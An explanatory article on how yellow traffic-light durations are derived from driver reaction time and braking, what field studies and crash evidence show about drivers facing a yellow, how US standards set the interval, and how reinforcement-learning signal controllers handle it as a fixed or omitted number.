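# How optimizing controllers erode the human safety margins built into engineering standards

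## What human limits does a yellow light allow for?

A yellow light gives approaching drivers time to stop, or to reach the junction if they are too close to stop. The time they need depends on how fast they react and how hard they are willing to brake. Engineers allow for both when they set the signal, but the equipment usually receives this allowance as a single number, such as 3.6 seconds. Researchers are now training computer programs to run signals with as little delay as possible, and part of every yellow is delay. The yellow light therefore illustrates a wider problem with engineering standards, which often contain margins for human limits without stating what the margins are for.

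An attentive driver is traveling at 35 miles per hour, within the speed limit, on a level road. The light turns yellow for 3.0 seconds when the car is 170 feet from the stop line. The driver takes about a second to notice the change and move a foot to the brake, and the car keeps its speed during that time. If the driver then brakes firmly but comfortably, the car stops about 13 feet past the line. If the driver keeps going instead, the light turns red with the car still 16 feet short of the line. With a 3.6-second yellow, the car would have reached the line before the light turned red.

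The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the US national standard for traffic signs and signals, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) defines the yellow change interval as the first interval after green, when the signal shows steady yellow. A short red clearance interval may follow, when all conflicting directions have red so the junction can empty before the next conflicting green. A phase is a set of traffic movements that have green together, such as the two directions of through traffic on the main road. The MUTCD counts the yellow and red clearance intervals after the green as part of the phase.

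Changing from one phase to another reduces a junction's capacity. Lost time is the part of each signal cycle (one full round of the phases) in which no traffic stream is effectively moving. Some of it occurs at the start of green, while the first drivers in the queue get going, and some at the end, while the flow dies away and the junction empties. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Analysis Procedures Manual Version 2* (2025) adds the two losses for each phase, then sums them over the phases that govern the junction's capacity. If four such phases lose 4 seconds each in a 90-second cycle, 74 seconds remain for moving traffic. Under the manual's formula, the ratio of demand to capacity is then about 22% higher than it would be with no lost time.

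So there is always a reason to want shorter yellows, and the reason to keep them long is that drivers need time to respond. The MUTCD's general principles advise that a traffic control device should "Give adequate time for proper response". The timing plan for a particular junction contains only the resulting duration, such as 3.6 seconds. That number is an implicit margin, meaning an allowance for human limits that a standard includes as a number without stating the reason in a form a machine can use.

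### The shortest yellow that works

The usual way of calculating the minimum length of a yellow light comes from *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, by Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) of the General Motors research laboratories. They asked whether the rules of the day could leave a driver who kept to the speed limit too close to the junction to stop and too far away to get through. Their answer uses only school mechanics. Let v be the approach speed, t the perception-reaction time (the time from the start of yellow until the driver begins to brake), a the rate of deceleration and Y the length of the yellow.

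Stopping comes in two parts. During the reaction time the car keeps its speed and covers a distance of v × t. Then it brakes at the constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds. The speed falls evenly from v to zero, so the average over that time is v/2 and the braking distance is v²/2a. Together:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Gazis and colleagues called this the critical distance. A driver closer than this when the yellow begins cannot stop at the line without decelerating faster than a. A longer yellow does not change that, because the expression does not include the yellow's duration, Y.

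A driver who continues at a steady speed v travels v × Y during a yellow light of duration Y. A car farther than this from the stop line when the light turns yellow will reach the line on red.

Trouble arises when v × Y is smaller than the stopping distance. Between the two lies a stretch of road, the dilemma zone, where a driver can neither stop comfortably nor reach the junction before red. The zone vanishes when the distance covered during yellow is at least as long as the stopping distance:

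vY ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

Dividing both sides by v gives the kinematic equation for the minimum yellow:

Y = t + v/(2a)

The 1960 version was stricter. Gazis and colleagues wanted the whole car to clear the junction before red, so they added a third term, (w + L)/v, for a junction of width w and a car of length L. In their example, a 15-foot car approaches a 65-foot junction at 45 mph, with a 1-second reaction and braking at 16 ft/s². The minimum yellow is 4.28 seconds, including about 1.2 seconds to cross. Later practice moved the crossing time into the red clearance interval. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* describes this as typical of states where drivers may lawfully enter the junction at any time during the yellow.

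Slope changes the braking term, because gravity works against the brakes downhill and with them uphill:

Y = t + v/(2a + 2Gg)

Here G is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 ft/s², and g is the slope as a fraction, negative for a descent. FHWA's rule of thumb, which comes close to this, adds a tenth of a second for every 1% of downgrade and subtracts the same for every 1% of upgrade.

The driver at 35 mph is traveling 51.3 feet per second. American engineers most often use a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 ft/s². With those values, the car covers 51 feet during the reaction and 132 feet under braking, about 183 feet in all. Covering that distance at 51.3 feet per second takes 3.6 seconds, which is the minimum yellow. In a 3.0-second yellow the car covers only 154 feet, which leaves a dilemma zone of about 29 feet. The driver at 170 feet was in the middle of it. *Traffic Signal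 Systems Operations and Design*, a university textbook, works the same case for a 40-foot junction and a 20-foot car and adds a little over a second of red clearance for the crossing.

The shortfall grows quickly with speed. The table compares a fixed 3.0-second yellow with the minimum yellow for a level road, calculated from the same two human values.

| Approach speed | Stopping distance | Minimum yellow | Distance covered in 3.0 s | Dilemma zone with a 3.0 s yellow |
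|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 104 ft | 2.8 s | 110 ft | none |
| 35 mph | 183 ft | 3.6 s | 154 ft | 29 ft |
| 45 mph | 284 ft | 4.3 s | 198 ft | 86 ft |
| 55 mph | 406 ft | 5.0 s | 242 ft | 164 ft |

A yellow of this length ends before a braking car has stopped, though people often assume it lasts until then. A driver who begins 183 feet from the line and brakes needs 6.1 seconds to stop. When the light turns red at 3.6 seconds, the car is still moving at about 17 mph, about 33 feet short of the line, but it will stop in time. The equation sets the length of the yellow for drivers who continue through the light. The braking driver matters only because the stopping distance determines how far back the last of those drivers can be.

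Yellow lights were often too short when the paper came out. Gazis and colleagues timed the yellow on 16 approaches around Detroit and calculated a minimum for 15 of them. At 13 of those 15, the actual yellow was shorter than that minimum, even when they assumed a 0.75-second reaction time and braking at 16 ft/s², which they called a very hard stop. Their minimum included the time to cross the intersection, so an engineer today would assign part of the shortfall to red clearance. They also relayed a report of a yellow of about 1.5 seconds at a California intersection where a driver had been ticketed for being there on red.

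### Which of the inputs are human

Gravity, slope, the width of the junction and the length of the car are physical quantities. Drivers choose their speed, but an engineer can measure it at the roadside. FHWA notes that agencies use either the posted limit or the 85th-percentile speed, the speed at or below which 85% of vehicles travel. The remaining inputs, reaction time and deceleration, describe people.

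The deceleration of 10 ft/s² describes what drivers will put up with. It is less than a third of the acceleration of gravity, while Gazis and colleagues put the most a car of their day could manage in ideal conditions at about six tenths. At 35 mph, a device that reacted instantly and braked at that 1960 limit would need a yellow of roughly 1.3 seconds, while the standard values give 3.6. More than two of those seconds allow for a human driver, who may have passengers, a wet road, or someone close behind.

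The 1-second reaction time also assumes that drivers at a signal expect a yellow. FHWA explains that this is why it is shorter than the reaction time used in road design, which has to allow for surprises. The assumption would be less reliable if a yellow came when drivers had learned not to expect one, even though the number in the timing plan would be the same.

The standard values, a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 ft/s², stand for a whole population of drivers, and small changes in either matter. At 35 mph they give a yellow of 3.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 4.1 seconds, and one who reacts in 1 second but brakes at only 8 ft/s² needs 4.2, so both have a dilemma zone under the standard yellow. The textbook derives the formula by assuming uniform speeds, car lengths and reactions, then states that none of these assumptions is true. McGee, Moriarty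 and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, did confirm 1 second and 10 ft/s² as working values, using roadside video from five states.

Even for a driver who matches the assumed values, the formula's guarantee is limited. *A review of the yellow interval dilemma* (Liu, Herman and Gazis, 1996) showed that the formula can remove the dilemma at a given junction for a car approaching at the speed limit. A slower car can need a longer yellow. With the crossing term included, as in 1960, a car in the 65-foot example needs 4.6 seconds at 20 mph but 4.3 seconds at 45 mph, because it takes longer to cross at the lower speed.

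Gazis and colleagues did not present their equation as a standard. They wrote that applying it might raise difficulties they would not consider, and hoped others would pursue the problem and "make certain that the driver is confronted with a solvable decision problem". That phrase is probably the best short statement of what a yellow light is for. Wherever the car is when the light changes, the driver should be able either to stop or to go through. The transport consultancy Kittelson reports that most American agencies now use some form of the equation. It also reports that the equation was derived for cars going straight, which is why the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) published an extended version for turning vehicles in 2020.

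### Dilemma zone and indecision zone

Engineers use "dilemma zone" for two different things, only one of which is a fault in the timing. The dilemma zone described in the 1960 paper comes from a yellow that is too short, and a longer yellow removes it, at least for drivers who match the assumed values.

The indecision zone is a stretch of road where drivers may be able either to stop or to go through, and they differ in which they do. Olson and Rothery (1961), in *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, watched drivers at five junctions and estimated the probability of stopping at each distance from the junction. In 1974 a committee of ITE members set the zone's borders at the points where 10% and 90% of drivers stop. McGee and colleagues use the common labels "Type I" for the dilemma zone and "Type II" for the indecision zone. They report that most studies since 1974 place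 the indecision zone between about 2.5 and 5.5 seconds of travel from the stop line. One federal handbook puts the far edge nearer, at 4.5 to 5 seconds.

At 35 mph the wider range runs from roughly 128 to 282 feet before the line, and the critical distance of 183 feet lies well inside it. Two drivers at that point may do opposite things, even under a perfectly timed yellow. If they are in the same lane and the one in front stops, the one behind may run into it. McGee and colleagues conclude that an indecision zone will exist at every yellow, whatever its length, because people will go on reacting differently. A controller can still affect how many cars are in the zone when the yellow begins by choosing when to end the green.

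### Controllers that learn

An ordinary signal controller follows settings that an engineer has entered, such as fixed green times or a rule that extends the green while detectors register more cars. An optimizing controller selects the action that does best on a numerical measure, such as the total time vehicles spend waiting. A learned controller gets its decision rule from training, usually by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its rule so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *VissimRL* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual state, action and reward for traffic signals. The state is the program's input, which consists of which phase has green and for how long, how densely each lane is filled, and how long the queues are. In its "choose next phase" design, the program picks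 which phase gets green next, by default every five seconds, and may pick the current one again. The reward is a weighted sum that decreases with waiting time and increases with the number of vehicles served.

Training takes place in a simulator because an untrained program makes poor choices and has to make a great many of them. Chang and colleagues use Vissim, a commercial simulator that models individual vehicles. At each step the program reads the state and picks a phase, the simulator moves the traffic forward to the next decision, and the program receives the new state and the reward. One run covers 4,200 simulated seconds, of which the first 600 only fill the roads with traffic. Delay and waiting time fall steeply over the first several hundred thousand steps and then level off. Within the limits the programmers place on its actions, the finished rule reflects how the simulated cars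 behave and what the reward counts.

The yellow is normally one of those limits. In *VissimRL*, the software inserts 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds with all directions red whenever the phase changes, and the learned controller cannot shorten either. To the controller, a phase change is just an action that takes five seconds. Chang and colleagues say that these settings follow realistic requirements, and a 3-second yellow is common. But their simulated traffic has a desired speed of 50 km/h (about 31 mph), for which the American values give a yellow of 3.3 seconds. The difference amounts to a dilemma zone of about 13 feet. Other countries set the yellow by different rules, so this is not necessarily an error, but if it were, nothing in the controller's state or reward would reflect it.

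Other recent work also uses a 3-second yellow. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the program decides only how long each green lasts, while the phase order and the yellow are fixed. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), the program chooses both the phase and the lane markings every 20 seconds, with a 3-second yellow whenever the phase changes. Its reward is +1 if more vehicles got through than before and −1 if fewer did.

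Some simulators leave out the yellow. Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, train a controller to clear a path for ambulances and fire engines in a simulator called LightSim, where signal phases change instantly. LightSim models traffic as a flow between 75-metre cells, at up to 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. At that speed a real signal would need a yellow of about 3.5 seconds. Su and colleagues leave yellow and red clearance to future work, call the omission standard practice in this kind of research, and argue that it does not affect how the methods they compare rank against each other. That is open to doubt even for delay, since instant switching favours methods that switch often. A ranking by travel time also would not show whether a driver could have stopped.

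An engineer who finds a 3.6-second yellow in a timing plan can look up where the number came from and recalculate it if the speed limit rises, but a learned controller can do neither. What happens to an allowance for human limits when the controller receives only the number, or no number at all?

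## What have field studies found about drivers facing a yellow light?

The standard American yellow light is timed for a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 10 ft/s². McGee and colleagues checked both numbers on real roads. Between October 2009 and July 2010, they mounted a video camera on a 20-foot pole beside each of 83 intersection approaches in southeast Michigan, central Florida, southern California, and the part of Virginia and Maryland around Washington. The cameras recorded 328 hours of traffic, which technicians went through frame by frame. They used the regularly spaced lane markings to locate a car to about the nearest five feet, and could tell to a sixtieth of a second when its brake lights came on.

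At each signal change, the technicians looked for the last car to go through and the first to stop in every lane. They ignored turning cars and cars that were already braking when the light turned yellow, and they left wet roads out of the main analysis. They measured reaction time from the start of yellow until the brake lights came on. They calculated deceleration by dividing the car's approach speed by the time it took to stop once the brake lights came on. The table covers cars that stopped from less than 5.5 seconds' travel away.

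| Approach speed | Cars | Mean reaction time | Mean deceleration | Middle 70% of decelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 mph | 263 | 1.07 s | 8.1 ft/s² | 5.9–10.7 ft/s² |
| 30–40 mph | 763 | 1.03 s | 9.3 ft/s² | 7.0–11.4 ft/s² |
| 40–50 mph | 1,022 | 0.97 s | 10.5 ft/s² | 7.9–13.1 ft/s² |
| 50–60 mph | 353 | 0.94 s | 11.9 ft/s² | 9.5–14.5 ft/s² |
| All | 2,458 | 1.00 s | 10.1 ft/s² | 7.3–12.9 ft/s² |

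The averages matched the standard values, but individual drivers often differed from them widely. The standard deviation was 0.37 seconds for reaction time and 2.83 ft/s² for deceleration. Half the drivers reacted within 0.92 seconds, but 15% took longer than 1.33 seconds. The median deceleration was 9.65 ft/s², so more than half of the drivers who stopped braked more gently than the equation assumes.

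### Drivers who stopped and drivers who did not

All of these figures describe drivers who stopped. McGee and colleagues counted 4,820 cars at distances where some drivers stop and others continue. Of those, 2,606 stopped, 2,087 entered on yellow and 127 ran the red. For the 2,214 that kept going, the video doesn't show the drivers' reaction times or how hard they would have been willing to brake. This group probably includes a larger share of drivers who react slowly or brake gently, since both traits make it harder to stop. If so, the averages overstate how quickly drivers in general react and how hard they brake.

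There is also a mechanical reason to be careful with the braking figures. Suppose a car is T seconds of travel from the stop line when the light turns yellow, so its distance is v × T. After a reaction time t, the driver has v(T − t) left to brake in. Setting that equal to the braking distance v²/2a gives the deceleration needed to stop at the line:

a = v / (2(T − t))

Once a driver decides to stop, speed, distance and reaction time largely determine how hard the car must brake. At 45 mph with a 1-second reaction time, a driver 4.3 seconds from the stop line must brake at 10 ft/s². The required deceleration is 7.3 ft/s² from 5.5 seconds away and 16.5 ft/s² from 3 seconds away.

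The measurements show the same pattern. Drivers less than 4.5 seconds away braked at an average of 11.3 ft/s², and those farther back averaged 8.9. A driver 4.5 seconds away, about the middle of the sample, needs 11.5 ft/s² to stop from 55 mph, which is close to the 11.9 measured in the fastest group. The match is poor at low speeds, where 5.2 ft/s² is enough to stop from 25 mph but the slowest group averaged 8.1. Because drivers farther back braked more gently, the overall mean depends partly on the stretch of road the researchers chose to include. With a cutoff of 6 seconds instead of 5.5, it would probably have been lower.

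McGee and colleagues recommend using the average driver's reaction time and braking rate in the equation, rather than the more cautious 85th percentile for reaction time and 15th for braking. They reason that drivers who reacted slowly also braked harder, which made up for the lost time. But a driver who reacts slowly has to brake harder to stop at the line, and one who is unwilling to do so goes through the junction and drops out of the sample. The correlation shows that some slow-reacting drivers compensate, but not how many cannot or will not.

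### Where drivers stop and where they go

The indecision zone is easier to measure because video shows whether each driver stopped. Researchers divide each car's distance from the stop line at the start of yellow by its speed to get a travel time, then calculate the share of drivers who stopped at each travel time. In McGee and colleagues' data, 5% stopped from 2 seconds away, 18% from 3 seconds, 56% from 4, 87% from 5 and 97% from 6. The S-shaped curve they fitted to the individual decisions puts the zone's borders, where 10% and 90% of drivers stop, at about 2.5 and 5.2 seconds.

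Studies disagree about how speed affects this curve. McGee and colleagues found that the borders moved by only 0.2 seconds between 25 mph and 55 mph. In *Engineering Countermeasures to Reduce Red-Light-Running*, Bonneson, Zimmerman and Brewer (2002) of the Texas Transportation Institute cite an earlier study that put the probability of stopping from 4 seconds away at 0.6 for a driver at 35 mph and only 0.2 at 55 mph. They suggest that drivers underestimate how long they will take to reach the line, and do so more at higher speeds. The McGee study is newer and covers many more sites than most earlier work, so its small effect deserves more weight, but rounding can't explain the gap between the two results.

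The same review also gives figures for the effects of slope and nearby traffic. Among drivers traveling at 30 mph and 4 seconds from the intersection, about 38% stop on a 5% downhill slope and 66% on a 5% uphill slope. Other cars seem to matter even more. In a laboratory experiment, about half of the drivers 3 seconds away stopped when no other cars were nearby. That fell to a quarter with another car less than 2 seconds behind, and to 8% with cars close both in front and behind. The kinematic equation has no term for the car behind, though a driver who has just seen a yellow may reasonably worry more about that car than about the light.

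Drivers also react to how a signal usually operates. Van der Horst and Wilmink found that drivers were less likely to stop at signals that extend the green for approaching cars than at fixed-time signals. Bonneson and colleagues take this to mean that drivers learn which signals will stay green for them. Drivers traveling in a group through a series of coordinated greens may form a similar expectation. Changing the control strategy could therefore shift the stopping curve even if the length of the yellow stayed the same.

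McGee and colleagues chose several sites near a large Florida retirement community to record more older drivers, but they learned little about age because they couldn't see who was driving in the roadside video. Their literature review cites a 2007 experiment in which drivers aged 18 to 35 braked at 14.4 ft/s² on average and those 65 and over at 12.3 ft/s². At 45 mph, the slower braking requires about 0.4 seconds more yellow. In a 2008 test-facility experiment, older drivers varied more in where they stopped and where they kept going, and women were more likely to stop than men. In a 2005 survey, older people said they were more likely to stop.

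Among vehicles that stopped, vehicle type made no significant difference to reaction or braking. But Bonneson and colleagues found that 0.86% of heavy vehicles ran the red light at ten Texas junctions, compared with 0.38% of cars. These findings could both be true if truck drivers who would have had trouble stopping kept going, since the braking data would then exclude them. Heavy vehicles also ran the light later. About 80% of all red-light runners entered within 1.0 second of the start of red, while the same share of trucks entered within 1.7 seconds.

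The effect of distraction is even harder to measure. McGee and colleagues' review lists phone use among the influences on drivers at a yellow but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. On video, a driver who was looking at a phone and never saw the yellow can't be distinguished from any other driver who went through.

### What happens when the yellow gets longer

If a yellow is too short for drivers, lengthening it should reduce red-light running, and the Texas study tested this. The researchers counted for six hours on each of 20 approaches, made changes at most of them, and counted for six more hours two to six months later. Across the project, 586 of about 143,000 vehicles ran a red light. More than half of these violations came in the first half-second of red, so extending the yellow even slightly could make many of these entries legal.

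The engineers lengthened the yellow on seven approaches by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, 0.8 on average. The number of red-light runners fell from 113 in 42 hours to 58 in the next 42, a drop of 52% after correcting for slightly heavier exposure in the second count. Over the same period, red-light running rose by a third on approaches the engineers had not changed in College Station and Richardson, two of the cities involved. Compared with those approaches, the longer yellows cut red-light running by 70%, although only two approaches served as the comparison.

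The team also built a statistical model using data from all 20 approaches, in which each added second of yellow roughly halves red-light running. The model still predicts about two red-light runners an hour on an ordinary approach that carries 600 vehicles an hour and uses the yellow time given by the kinematic equation.

In the same model, red-light running depends on how often the signal changes, because some drivers must decide at each yellow whether to stop. Lengthening the cycle from 90 to 110 seconds should reduce violations by 18%. In the only direct trial, in Corpus Christi, violations rose by a quarter after the city lengthened the cycle, but there was no usable comparison site and the increase could have been due to chance. It is plausible that fewer yellows mean fewer violations, but the trial did not confirm it.

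Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008), in *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*, studied six approaches at two junctions in Philadelphia. The city first lengthened the yellow by about a second, then installed red-light cameras several months later. The study compared these sites with three junctions in a neighboring state that had no cameras and no change to the yellow. Violations fell by 36% after the yellow was lengthened. About a year after the cameras were installed, violations had fallen a further 96% from that lower level.

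For every 100 initial violations, 64 remained after the longer yellow and two or three after the cameras. The threat of a fine cannot help someone who is physically unable to stop in time, so most of the drivers who still ran the light after the yellow was lengthened must have been able to stop, or at least able to drive in a way that would have let them. Bonneson and colleagues make the same distinction between "unavoidable" violations, by drivers who believe they cannot stop or do not notice that they should, and "avoidable" ones, by drivers who could stop but choose not to. Longer yellows mainly reduce the unavoidable kind.

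### Do drivers use up the extra time?

Some engineers object that a longer yellow only teaches drivers to enter later. Van der Horst and Wilmink described how this could happen. With a short yellow, a driver who decides to stop sees the light turn red before reaching the line, which confirms the decision. With a long yellow, the light is still yellow after the driver has stopped at the line, so next time that driver may not stop. Their data fit this explanation, since half of drivers 4 seconds away stopped when the yellow lasted 3 seconds, but only about a third did when it lasted 5.

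A study in Israel by Mahalel and Prashker found a similar effect with a different kind of warning. The indecision zone started 8 seconds from the stop line at signals where the green flashed for 3 seconds before a 3-second yellow, compared with 5 seconds at ordinary signals. Drivers had more notice of the red, but they disagreed about whether to stop over a longer stretch of road. Mahalel and Prashker cited evidence that a longer indecision zone means more rear-end crashes.

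Bonneson and colleagues estimated how much drivers adapted to the longer yellow. They used the times at which red-light runners had entered the intersection before the change to calculate how many would have entered legally under the longer yellow. If nobody had changed their behavior, violations should have fallen from 113 to 18, a drop of 84%, but they fell by only 52%. Adaptation thus removed a little over a third of the expected benefit within a few months. Bonneson and Zimmerman (2003) later turned this into practical advice in *Effect of Yellow-Interval Timing on Red-Light-Violation Frequency at Urban Intersections*. Lengthening the yellow by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds should cut violations by at least half, provided the yellow stays at or below 5.5 seconds, and is most worthwhile where the existing yellow is shorter than ITE's proposed formula recommends.

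Drivers' habits may take more than a few months to settle. The Philadelphia data reveal little about lasting effects, because the only count with longer yellows and no cameras took place several weeks after the change. Retting and Greene (1997), in *Influence of traffic signal timing on red-light running and potential vehicle conflicts*, studied short-term and sustained effects at about ten urban junctions after changes brought the yellow and red clearance times closer to ITE's proposal. They concluded that the reductions in violations and in potential right-angle conflicts can last.

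The objection is partly right, because drivers do adapt to a longer yellow, which makes its benefit smaller than the arithmetic predicts. But the evidence does not support setting a yellow shorter than the equation gives on the ground that drivers would use up the extra time. The evidence also comes from signals where the yellow changed once and then stayed fixed, so drivers could get used to it. We can infer little from it about a yellow whose length varies from one cycle to the next.

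### Fewer violations and fewer crashes

When violations fall, crashes do not necessarily fall by as much. McGee and colleagues timed 392 cars at the front of the queue on the cross street and found that they started moving an average of 1.1 seconds after their light turned green and took 4.1 seconds to reach the nearest lane where they could hit someone. A driver who enters half a second into the red will usually be out of the way by then. Bonneson and colleagues estimated that halving red-light running would cut right-angle and left-turn crashes by about a quarter. They based that estimate on crash records from only 12 approaches or pairs of approaches, and they gave a 20% chance that red-light running had no effect in their model.

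The best evidence on crashes comes from an experiment with random assignment, which is rare in road engineering. Retting, Chapline and Williams (2002), in *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-Timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals*, divided 122 junctions at random into an experimental group and a control group. Of the 51 eligible experimental junctions, 40 needed new timings to match ITE's proposed practice. Over the next three years the experimental junctions did better than the controls on each of three measures:

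| Crashes over three years | Change relative to controls | P value |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 8% fewer | 0.08 |
| Injury crashes | 12% fewer | 0.03 |
| Pedestrian and bicycle crashes | 37% fewer | 0.03 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the new timings had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for all crashes is not quite statistically significant, but the other two are.

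Three years is long enough for drivers to have adapted, so the injury result also addresses part of the objection about habits. However, the new timings covered both the yellow and the red clearance, so the benefit could have come from either.

The result is harder to interpret when broken down by type of crash. The CMF Clearinghouse is a database of crash modification factors. Engineers multiply the expected number of crashes at a site by such a factor to allow for a change there, so a factor below 1 means fewer crashes. For the randomized experiment, CMF Clearinghouse's *Modify change plus clearance interval to ITE 1985 Proposed Recommended Practice* gives 0.96 for angle crashes, the type one would most expect better timing to prevent, and 1.08 for rear-end crashes with injuries. Both have a standard error of 0.21, so neither differs measurably from 1, which would mean no effect. The strongest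 benefit was to pedestrians and cyclists, who are not included in the kinematic equation for cars.

A later evaluation by Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) looked at the yellow more or less on its own, at sites where it became exactly 1 second longer. CMF Clearinghouse's *Increase yellow change interval* lists a factor of 1.14 for all crashes, a 14% increase, with a standard error of 0.177. The factors are 0.93 for rear-end crashes and 1.08 for angle crashes, both with larger standard errors. The all-crash result is consistent with anything from about 20% fewer crashes to about 50% more. It does not show that longer yellows are dangerous, nor does it support the claim that adding a second of yellow makes any junction safer.

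Much of the official case for longer yellows comes from the same few studies. In its list of proven safety measures, FHWA credits well-timed yellows with 36 to 50% less red-light running, 8 to 14% fewer crashes and 12% fewer injury crashes. Those figures come from a literature review by McGee and colleagues, who considered them the best estimates from the better-designed studies. Across all the studies they reviewed, reductions in red-light running were as high as 90%, but some of those studies had weak designs. They also noted that rear-end crashes increased in several studies after the yellow became longer.

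There is good evidence that lengthening a short yellow to the calculated length reduces violations, and fairly good evidence that correcting yellow and red clearance together reduces injuries. There is little evidence on the effects of lengthening a yellow that is already adequate.

### One number for many drivers

At 45 mph, the equation gives a yellow time of 4.3 seconds for the standard driver. In the field data for 40 to 50 mph, 15% of the drivers who stopped took longer than 1.30 seconds to react. A driver with that reaction time and standard braking needs 4.6 seconds of yellow. In the same data, 15% of the drivers who stopped braked at less than 7.9 ft/s². A driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at that rate needs 5.2 seconds. These estimates are probably high, because many of the gentle brakers had plenty of room and might have braked harder if necessary. On the other hand, the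 estimates leave out all the drivers who went through the light.

Speed adds to the variation among drivers. McGee and colleagues measured 3,632 freely moving cars on 60 approaches and found that the 85th-percentile speed was typically about 7 mph above the limit. A yellow calculated for a 35 mph limit lasts 3.6 seconds, but a driver traveling at 42 mph needs 4.1 seconds.

Weather also affects how drivers respond to a yellow light, according to experiments at Virginia Tech. In *Design of Wet Surface Traffic Signal Timing Change Intervals*, Li (2011) collected 648 decisions to stop or go from volunteers who drove at 45 mph on a test road in Virginia, in rain and on wet pavement. The drivers were under 40, 40 to 59, or 60 and over. Li combined these records with dry-weather data that the same research group had gathered in 2008, and modeled how reaction time and braking varied with road surface,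 slope, age, sex and distance from the junction. According to the models, wet roads need a longer yellow, so drivers must have reacted more slowly in the wet, braked more gently, or both.

McGee and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference in reaction or braking between wet and dry roads. The conflict with the Virginia experiments may be partly due to the setting, since volunteers in an instrumented car on a closed road, unlike commuters, know they are being watched. But the Virginia experiments had an advantage over roadside video because the researchers knew who was driving.

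The Virginia work also changes how the yellow is chosen. Li's method uses distributions of reaction times and braking rates instead of a single value for each. A simulation combines them into a distribution of the yellow times that drivers need, and the engineer then picks a level of reliability. At 85% reliability, the yellow is long enough for 85% of the modeled drivers. Li provides tables of these yellow times for 35, 45 and 55 mph, for all drivers together and for each age group and sex. Unlike the 3.6 seconds in an ordinary timing plan, each duration in the tables comes with the share of drivers it should serve. Li also suggests that connected cars could use the tables to warn individual drivers before the light turns red.

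## How do standard-setters choose the length of the yellow?

Li's tables give the share of drivers each yellow should serve, but the American national standard does not require engineers to calculate that share. Section 4F.17 of the MUTCD's 11th edition covers the yellow and red clearance intervals. Its main requirement is that the "duration of the yellow change interval shall be determined using engineering practices." The section describes the yellow only as a warning that permission to proceed is ending, and it does not mention reaction time or braking.

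The MUTCD distinguishes standards, which agencies must follow, from guidance, which they should follow unless they have good reason not to. The range of 3 to 6 seconds for the yellow is guidance, but the rule that its duration "shall not vary on a cycle-by-cycle basis" within a timing plan is a standard. A signal with one plan for the morning rush and another for the night may have a different yellow in each.

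Other parts of the signal cycle get less protection than the yellow. A controller may lengthen the red clearance for a single cycle if its detectors predict that a car will run the red. When a fire engine or a train takes control of the signal, the controller may cut the pedestrian walk signal short, but it must still show the full yellow. The MUTCD bans flashing greens and countdowns that warn drivers of a coming yellow, because research has found they increase crashes. This finding is consistent with the longer indecision zone Mahalel and Prashker found in Israel.

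"Engineering practices" is a broad term. The 2009 edition of the MUTCD, quoted in ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023), referred engineers to two ITE handbooks for suitable methods. The equivalent section of the 2023 edition names no handbooks. ITE is a professional society, and road agencies may adopt or ignore its recommended practices.

*Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study* (Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the methods for FHWA. Some agencies don't use the kinematic equation. They rely on engineering judgment, use the same yellow at every junction, or divide the approach speed in miles per hour by 10, so that a 35 mph road gets 3.5 seconds. Dividing by 10 gives a result close to the equation's at ordinary speeds, but it includes no reaction time or braking rate that anyone could check. Another method is based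 on how drivers behave and sets a yellow long enough for 95% of those who keep going. Studies in the 1980s estimated this at 4 to 5 seconds, whatever the speed.

State laws differ on what a yellow permits, which complicates the choice. Some let drivers enter the junction at any time during the yellow, while others let them enter only if they can clear it before the red. Cesme and colleagues found that, after some 70 years of research, the profession still has no consensus on how to calculate the length of the yellow.

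### The same equation, different yellows

Maryland has written the kinematic equation into law. Under the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Minimum Yellow Change Intervals* (2004), an approach with camera enforcement must have a yellow at least as long as this formula gives:

Y = 1.0 + 0.733S / (D + 0.32G)

S is the approach speed in miles per hour, D the deceleration in ft/s² and G the slope in percent. This is the usual equation with the unit conversions already done. The agency rounds the result up to the next half second and keeps it between 3.0 and 6.0 seconds. For a level approach at 35 mph, with braking at 10 ft/s², the formula gives 3.57 seconds, so the law requires 4.0. The regulation defines every letter in the formula but does not identify the 1.0 as the driver's reaction time or give a value for D.

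Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guidelines for Determining TS Change Clearance Intervals by ITE* compares the state highway agency's more general rules with ITE's. If nobody has measured speeds on a road, Maryland's engineers add 5 mph to the posted limit. They round the yellow up to the next half second and never go below 3.5 seconds. ITE adds 7 mph and rounds the speed up to the next multiple of 5, so it uses 45 mph for a road with a 35 mph limit. It rounds the yellow up to the next tenth of a second.

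The table shows the resulting yellow lengths for cars going straight on a level road. The last two columns come from the Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval for Through Movement*.

| Posted limit | Equation at the posted limit | Maryland highway practice | ITE 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.8 s | 3.5 s | 3.6 s |
| 35 mph | 3.6 s | 4.0 s | 4.4 s |
| 45 mph | 4.3 s | 5.0 s | 5.1 s |
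| 55 mph | 5.0 s | 5.5 s | 5.8 s |

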